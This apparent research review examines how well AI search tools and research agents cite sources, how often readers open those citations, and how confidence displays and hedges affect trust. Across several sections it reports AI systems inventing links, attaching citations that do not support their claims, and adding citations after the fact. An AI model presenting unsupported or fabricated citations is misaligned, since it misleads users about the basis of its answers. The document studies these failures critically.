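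Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about George Harrison. In one version of the reply, four claims each have one citation that supports them, and the other six have no citations. Precision is 4/4, or 100%, but recall is 4/10, or 40%, so a reader can trust every link but can't check most of the claims. In another version, every claim has three citations. Nine claims are supported by exactly one of their three citations, and the tenth by none. Recall is 9/10, or 90%, but precision is 9/30, or 30%, so a reader can check nearly every claim but has to open many pages that don't help.

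Among real products, too, one can have higher recall but lower precision than another. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people judged some of the first search engines that wrote their own answers. Microsoft's Bing Chat had a recall of 58.7% and a precision of 89.5%, while its rival NeevaAI had a recall of 67.6% and a precision of 72.0%.

Later studies define recall and precision somewhat differently. The grading prompts in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, give zero recall to a factual claim that lacks a needed citation. But they count a citation as precise even if the passage supports only some of the claim's key points. Other audits leave out uncited claims, which makes their figures look better.

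### Audits from 2025

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Some invented links, and paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Because the test measured whether the tools could find the source of a given text, it is only indirect evidence about whether cited sources support the claims attached to them.

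*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 45% had at least one significant problem. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. These are percentages of answers, so an answer with one bad attribution counts the same as an answer with ten.

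In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program called SourceCheckup to check whether cited sources supported medical statements, covering seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

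### Audits from 2026

Newer audits supersede these figures for current search summaries and research agents, but not for news. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to repeat its study regularly. Three of the newer audits cover Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and extracted 98,020 claims from the resulting overviews. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and the cited pages contradicted each other on 1.4%.

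Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ran a similar test in September 2026 with 3,611 health questions and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements. That figure excludes factual statements with no citation, which made up 21% of all statements. Counting those as failures, as a strict recall measure would, lowers it to about 40%.

| | What the auditors tested | What counted as the source | Share that passed |
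|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | Any page cited in the overview | 89% of claims |
| Webb | AI Overviews, hard factual questions | Linked passages | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | Pages cited for that statement | 57% of cited statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading models as research agents | The single cited page | 39% to 77% of citations |

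Harder questions can't explain much of why Agnoli and colleagues got a worse result than Xu and colleagues, though Agnoli and colleagues suggest they are part of the reason. Before correction for the checker's errors, the support rate in Agnoli and colleagues' study was 52% for the least complex questions and 46% for the most complex. Xu and colleagues also found that health was the best-supported topic, at 95%, although they had only 74 health overviews.

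The counting rules probably matter more. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, even in vaguer terms, and the typical overview cited eight pages. Readers who follow the links beside claims may therefore find support for fewer than the reported 89%. However, the researchers couldn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%.

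*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for *The New York Times*. Of 1,609 Google AI Overviews, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi compared claims with the passages Google linked to, so support elsewhere on the same page didn't count.

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a newspaper article reprinted by the Miami Herald, reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their cited sources rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Webb's breakdown shows that both figures are percentages of all answers, including incorrect ones, and come from only 158 questions. Among correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from about 42% to about 60%. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, but it may not hold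 for other questions. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches.

Research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, have lower scores. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. Among the 11 leading commercial ones, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic. But the cited page supported the claim for only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations. The scoring may be too harsh on claims that combine sources, because it judged each citation separately. If one page gives Harrison's birth date and another gives the album's release date, neither alone supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out.

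Citations got worse as agents were allowed to search more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures at 2 calls may rest on few citations, because an agent that can search only twice has little to cite, but GPT-5.4's share also fell between higher limits, from 46% at 10 calls to 37% at 100.

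Many of the errors may arise when agents combine sources. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open research systems, in which some agents search and summarize and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the errors it introduced were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source that an earlier agent had supplied. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes raised citation recall by about five percentage points.

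### How far automated checkers agree with people

All the 2026 audits above use an AI model to judge whether sources support claims, since checking tens of thousands of claims by hand would take too long. Published comparisons with human judges exist for four of them, and the table shows the three with an overall agreement rate. For the fourth, which uses Oumi's checker, Webb reports only the checker's two error rates, 0% and about 3%, on a sample of 25 accurate overviews. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

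| | Checker | Sample | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 100 claims | 98% | – |
| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi-8B | 100 statements | 81% | 0.61 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences | 76% | 0.62 |

Hirsch and colleagues' checker had a harder task because it also had to identify the type of error. Their human judges agreed with each other only moderately better, with a kappa of 0.71. The 98% for Xu and colleagues may be too high, because their judges worked from the references that the checker had already matched to each claim, which could hide cases where the checker failed to find the right page. Also, only 20 of the 100 verdicts came from the "clearly supported" category, although it held 85% of all claims.

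An agreement of 81% sounds decent, but it can move the headline figure by ten points. Let $r$ be the true share of supported statements, $s$ the chance that the checker accepts a supported statement, and $f$ the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. The share it accepts is

$$a = sr + f(1-r), \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

People judged 67 of the 100 statements in Agnoli and colleagues' sample to be supported. The checker accepted 51 of these 67 and 3 of the other 33, so $s = 0.76$ and $f = 0.09$. Across the whole audit, the checker accepted 47.1% of statements. Using the formula, we estimate that 56.7% were supported. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because $s$ and $f$ come from only 100 statements.

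In medicine, SourceCheckup's checker agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than doctors agreed with one another, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). This supports using the checker, but the doctors' disagreements also mean that whether a source supports a claim is partly a matter of opinion. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their checker's judgments by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. It is therefore safer to compare models within one audit than across audits.

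### Four ways a citation can fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Wallat and colleagues add a fourth question, whether the model used the source at all.

Invented sources are the easiest to catch. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode had the highest rate, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but they could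 be too high, because a real page that has since gone offline and was never archived would also count as invented.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own answers, which cut the share of dead links from 5–16% to below 1%. A specialized product can also do well without this step. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 references from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and confirmed none as invented. They didn't test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

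The audits of citation support mostly measure cases where a real source doesn't support the claim, which a link checker can't catch. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that instruction.

Sometimes the cited sources are incomplete or contradict themselves. The *New York Times* article describes an overview that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, when it opened in 1986. One linked page had no date, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. A checker that stopped at the first sentence matching the claim would have passed the wrong date.

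An audit of citation support would count a citation as a success if the source supports the claim, even if the source is unreliable. For example, Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the fictional victory.

The same problem arises with political sources, where it matters more. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the rating company NewsGuard examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

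### Citations added after the fact

The remaining fault is citing a source that played no part in producing the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Checking whether the source supports the claim can't detect it, so researchers change the sources and see what happens to the citations.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats and extends a test by Wallat and colleagues. A model answered a question using five retrieved passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon,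 the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14% to 15% of claims on two question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from this model with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed smaller effects.

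In a variant of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% without the added words. Without this control, the high citation rate could be mistaken for an effect of the added words.

The test shows that these small models sometimes choose a citation by matching words, and that rewarding correct answers doesn't stop this. However, these rates don't measure the share of citations that models add after the fact. The added words make the altered passage look like partial evidence, so a model could carelessly read it as support and cite it. The test also misses cases where a model answers from memory and then cites the right article.

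The evidence for deployed products is more circumstantial. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no correlation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews without citations scored 40% of the available points, and those with citations scored 39%. These results could mean that Gemini wrote mostly from memory and found the links later, or that it used the pages but they often lacked the advice that doctors wanted. Agnoli and colleagues note that telling these explanations apart would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

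## Do readers open and check the sources?

Most readers don't open the sources. In records of ordinary browsing, people opened a cited page on about 1% of visits to Google's AI summaries and went to an outside website in about 5% of ChatGPT sessions. Far more people say they would click. Even people who never open the citations trust answers more when they have them, including when the citations are unrelated to the answer.

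### Browsing records

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. It covers 900 US adults who agreed to share their browsing data. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one, and an ordinary search result on another 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

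The researchers had no direct record of clicks. They reran the searches in April and counted a click on a source if the next page someone visited was among the first three sources in the summary. This method misses clicks on later sources and on links that had changed since March. It also overcounts a little, because a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted toward the summary. The true figure could be 2% or 3%, but it is unlikely to be large. Some of the 8% who clicked an ordinary result may also have done so to check the summary.

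Google shows summaries more often when people search with a question, and they may be satisfied with an answer on the results page. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted for the wording and length of the search and for differences between people in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. People still clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared, although observational data can't show that the summaries caused the drop.

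*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) has the largest dataset for chatbots, with 409,133 reconstructed ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People went from ChatGPT to an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. A session can contain many messages. In July 2025, the only month with good data on single messages, people visited an outside website after 1.3% of messages, close to the figure for Google's summaries.

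About 74% of the households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside site from it. Low use could explain most of this, even without a large group who never check anything, because the average household had only about seven sessions. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of a visit, about two thirds of households with seven sessions would have no visits.

A bigger problem is that many sessions had no sources to open. MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat* quotes an estimate by Semrush, a marketing software company, that the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search varied between 15% and 66%. If all the visits came from sessions with a search, the rate for those sessions would be between 8% and 36%. This range is rough because the two studies cover different periods. Some of the visits may also not be checks, since people may follow a link to use a tool or buy a product that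 ChatGPT recommended.

Click rates are lower when measured per link rather than per answer, since one answer can contain many links. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file on one publisher's pages. ChatGPT displayed links to one of the most successful pages 610,775 times, and users clicked them 4,238 times, or 0.69%.

In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from Asta, an AI assistant for scientific research. One mode lists papers, and another writes a report with citations. Users opened a paper from at least 15% of the lists, but from only about 4% to 5.5% of the reports.

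The figure for reports understates how often readers check sources, because clicking a citation in Asta first opens a card with excerpts from the paper, which may be all a reader needs to check the claim. The interviewers in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed people similar pop-up panels. The rate of clicks on Asta's excerpts was 27% higher on users' fourth query than on their first, apparently because some users learn to check or because those who check are more likely to keep using the tool.

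### People say they would click more often

Press Gazette's *Unreliable AI answers are good enough for most users of platforms* reports a study in which 34% of respondents said they would click at least one media link in a Google search with an AI summary, and 26% said the same for ChatGPT. The 34% is far higher than the 1% in the browsing data, though the two aren't exactly comparable because the study asked about links to media sites.

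People also click more when someone is watching. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan et al., 2025) reports two studies with similar questions. In the first, 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher while they used ChatGPT, and the source-clicking rate was 64%. In the second, an online experiment, it was 26%. The rate in daily life is probably even lower, since these participants were paid to find the right answer and had only one response to examine.

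People asked to judge accuracy may still not check the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but didn't mention the references to them. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%, yet the students were mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve participants are too few to rank the chatbots reliably, but the low click rates agree with the larger studies.

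### What sources do to people's answers

In their online experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. The 308 participants each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw a prepared response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

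| Response from Theta | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy over the two kinds of question. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, but participants who saw sources without an explanation still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

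Sources alone gave the best overall accuracy here, but only because Theta was wrong so often. Adding an explanation to the sources raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, sources with an explanation would give higher overall accuracy than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Current models are well above that on many kinds of question, although participants might become less careful with an AI that was nearly always right.

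Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Opening sources roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of clicking, since people who chose to click may already have been more careful. Yet the people who clicked still got 63% of the questions wrong when Theta was wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. After opening a page, a reader still has to find the passage, notice that it conflicts with the answer, and decide which to believe.

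Readers could spot some errors without a source, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because only three explanations were contradictory and the researchers didn't control which ones.

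### A button that does the checking

If the effort of opening and reading a page puts people off, more of them should use an easier check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that tested this with 477 people. Each participant sent one prepared question to a supposed health assistant, which gave a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

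Participants found the more conversational version more credible. Each participant also saw one of four designs: a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, an optional button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a compulsory version of that button, or no icon or button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who just saw the warning icon.

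Half is far more than the share of people who open links in daily use, and the lower effort may explain part of the difference. But the participants believed they were helping to test a new product, and a prominent button probably attracts more attention in a single exchange than it would after a hundred. Because every answer was false, the experiment also can't show whether the button made people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious. Testing that would require some true answers, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

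### Trust in citations that support nothing

Citations could raise trust because readers check them, or simply because they are there. To separate these explanations, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave some participants random citations in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. The 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got the top results of a web search for the answer's text, while others got the random citations, which were links left over from earlier participants' questions.

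Ding and colleagues report that participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, where checking meant moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one. When participants checked random citations, the increase in trust disappeared. They rated those answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance.

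So readers who don't look at a citation can trust it even when it is useless. Participants also trusted the "relevant" citations, although nobody had tested whether they supported the answer. The software found these citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, much like the after-the-fact citations described in the previous section.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in real conversations. It collected about 12,000 votes on a website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI search models, and pick the better one. More citations were associated with more wins. In about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each citation supported its claim. The estimated association with winning was practically the same for supporting citations (0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no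 clear association with winning or losing.

This is only a correlation. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also be longer or cover more of the question, and voters preferred longer answers. Voting for an answer also doesn't mean the voter believed it. Still, if voters had checked the links and cared whether they supported the claims, the two numbers should have been further apart.

Kim and colleagues' results fit with this if we separate ratings from decisions. Adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised participants' rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, although accurate sources would seldom support a wrong answer. But fewer participants adopted the answer. The same links can therefore make a wrong answer look better justified and help some readers reject it. Which effect matters more depends on how many readers check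 the sources and how good the sources are.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

Low click rates aren't necessarily a failure. Checking takes time, and most questions put to a search engine don't matter much. Suppose an answer has a probability $e$ of being wrong, a check has a probability $d$ of correcting the error, accepting the error would cost $L$, and the check costs $c$. Checking is worthwhile if

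$$e \times d \times L > c.$$

In Oumi's test, 9% of Google's AI summaries had the wrong answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, opening sources was associated with 12.8 points higher accuracy when the AI was wrong, and took about one extra minute. These rough figures imply that checking is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 90 minutes of the reader's time. Opening sources was also associated with 6.9 points higher accuracy when the AI was right, perhaps because participants who had doubted the answer accepted it after seeing the sources. Counting that benefit lowers the threshold to about 14 minutes. Either way, it makes sense to skip the check on a trivia question and do it before changing a medicine. Finding the relevant passage faster would lower the threshold further.

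People may check sources more often when it matters. Shi and colleagues found that people visited outside sites most often when they were also browsing sites for software developers (13.6% of sessions) or academic research (12.9%), and less often when they were browsing reference sites. This is consistent with selective checking, but developers may have been fetching code or documentation. Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, which also suggests that they mainly check answers they doubt.

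Doubt is a poor guide to which answers to check if it has little to do with errors, though. Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong (28.2% and 27.9% without an explanation, 25.0% and 22.1% with one). The questions were deliberately difficult, so people may be better at deciding what to check on subjects they know, but they need the AI most on unfamiliar ones.

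Another defense of not checking is that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. This works only if one of them notices an error and reports it, and the company corrects it before many more people read it. If 10,000 people see the same AI summary and 1% open a source, 100 of them have a chance to notice an error, but browsing records don't show whether anyone reported it or whether the company corrected it. The argument is weaker for chatbots, which usually write a new answer for each conversation, so an error may have only one reader.

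The research agents tested in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) did not open most of the pages they cited, and a typical reader won't open those pages either. Readers may also assume that the AI has read them. OpenAI's Luna opened 9% to 19% of the links it cited and OpenAI's Sol opened 16% to 30%, depending on the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 retrieved the full page for at most 3.5% of its citations, and Opus 5.5 for at most 2.3%. Search results can include text from a page, so the agents may have seen the relevant passage without opening it.

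## Do confidence displays change what people believe and decide?

Confidence displays change what people believe about an AI answer, but they improve decisions much less often. In several experiments, they raised or lowered people's trust in right and wrong answers alike. Decisions improved when warnings appeared on answers that were actually wrong, or when people who doubted an answer had a better way to find the right one.

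### A large experiment with small effects

*When Should I Trust This?*, by Greta Warren and colleagues, combines interviews with eight chatbot users, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States. In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about a health question, and 59% said the same about everyday questions such as recipes. Yet respondents seldom asked chatbots for a confidence rating. This and comparing several chatbots were the two least common of seven ways to check an answer.

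Each participant in the experiment studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which could be a text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The others saw only source icons or no indicator.

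Participants rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers had the same averages, respectively, so the confidence mark affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and even the low-confidence answers scored well above the midpoint of 3.

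The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. Trust now differed by nearly two standard deviations between right and wrong answers. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference, which is unsurprising because a confidence indicator adds no information once people know whether the answer is right.

Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after a high-confidence mark and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors more harshly, and that cautious indicators may therefore be better. Alternatively, people may have trusted the high-confidence answers more to begin with, and so had more trust to lose.

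The researchers assigned high and low confidence marks regardless of whether the answers were right. The best response to such marks is to ignore them, so the experiment can't show whether accurate marks would help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also only rated screenshots and had no decision to make. Someone about to take the blood pressure drug might consider a "30%" mark far more carefully, and with repeated use people might learn whether the marks deserve attention. The experiment does provide good evidence that a confidence mark from an unfamiliar chatbot changes first impressions only a little.

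### How people read "85%" and "I'm not sure"

The eight interviewees disagreed about what a confidence percentage means, which may partly explain the weak effects. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

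People interpret the same confidence score differently, and this leads them to act differently. Suppose a ten-sentence answer is marked "85%". One reader thinks the whole answer is probably right, and another expects one or two false sentences. A third thinks most of it matches the source, and a fourth sees no need to check anything. All four reactions are understandable because developers use such numbers in different ways. The score in Google's citation field, for example, indicated support from the source.

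Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact, though some found the percentages vague without an explanation of how the chatbot had calculated them. In the experiment, however, initial trust in the chatbot was lowest among people who saw percentages and highest among those who saw text labels. The eight interviewees were all under 30, and the sample is too small to show how common each view is.

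Hedging words seem more natural than numbers, and people respond to them strongly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people would rely on a trivia answer that began with a particular phrase:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
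| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The phrases are mostly in a sensible order, but "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 points even though they mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. A developer who picked whichever sounded better could change readers' behavior a lot without meaning to. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact order is uncertain.

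The effect of a hedge can also depend on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited three groups of 45 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in each of their two languages, with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

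People relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. The same people answered in both languages, so the difference probably comes from the language, not the participants. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so they may be less likely to read a hedge as a sign of doubt. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more than in English, but this protects Japanese readers less than one would expect from the rate alone.

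The researchers also estimated the risk of overreliance, meaning that people accept an AI answer that is wrong. They multiplied how often people relied on confidently worded replies by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when worded confidently | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
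| Estimated risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The estimate combines people's behavior on geography trivia with GPT-4o's errors on academic questions. It also assumes that people can't spot any errors themselves. That was true in this task because they never saw the answer, but in real use people would catch some errors from the content. The figures apply only to confidently worded answers, which were less common in Japanese than in German or Mandarin.

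Rathi and colleagues add that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatically confident ones. People therefore read an answer with no hedge as confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

### Readers perceive less than models register

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the information in a model's token probabilities reaches people who read its explanations. Participants read explanations without confidence scores from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

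The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made this overconfidence worse. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanation's length and whether it began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57).

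The opening words also had a strong effect, so the researchers tested whether wording that matched the model's token probability would inform readers better. After the experiment, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match. In that subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

Nobody in the experiment used a model that always hedged at the right time. People who did might learn to rely on its hedges and improve further, or they might tire of the same phrases after a week and stop reading them. The models tested are also old, although the default wording of newer ones is still often a poor guide to their accuracy, as described earlier.

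Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested what people do after reading a hedge. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and a fourth had no AI. In two of the AI groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge.

Participants who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") had less confidence in the AI, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly than those who saw none. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. These results are a reason to test exact phrases before using them, though they don't prove that first-person hedges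 work better.

Random hedges could improve accuracy, even though they were unrelated to which answers were wrong, probably because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss and participants could follow links and search the web. Anything that moved participants away from the AI and toward other sources would tend to help. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, most of the same hedges would have cast doubt on correct answers.

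### Marks on words, arguments or the whole answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show readers which parts of an answer to doubt. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could open the links in the answers or search Google from the same page.

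One group saw no uncertainty marks, and another saw a bar with a single number for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own number. The researchers call these relation-level marks. The last group saw the text with low-probability tokens highlighted in red, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

The marks on words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so people's accuracy stayed at about 65%. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so most of the text has no marks and looks safe. Even a false sentence can be made up entirely of predictable words and so have no marks.

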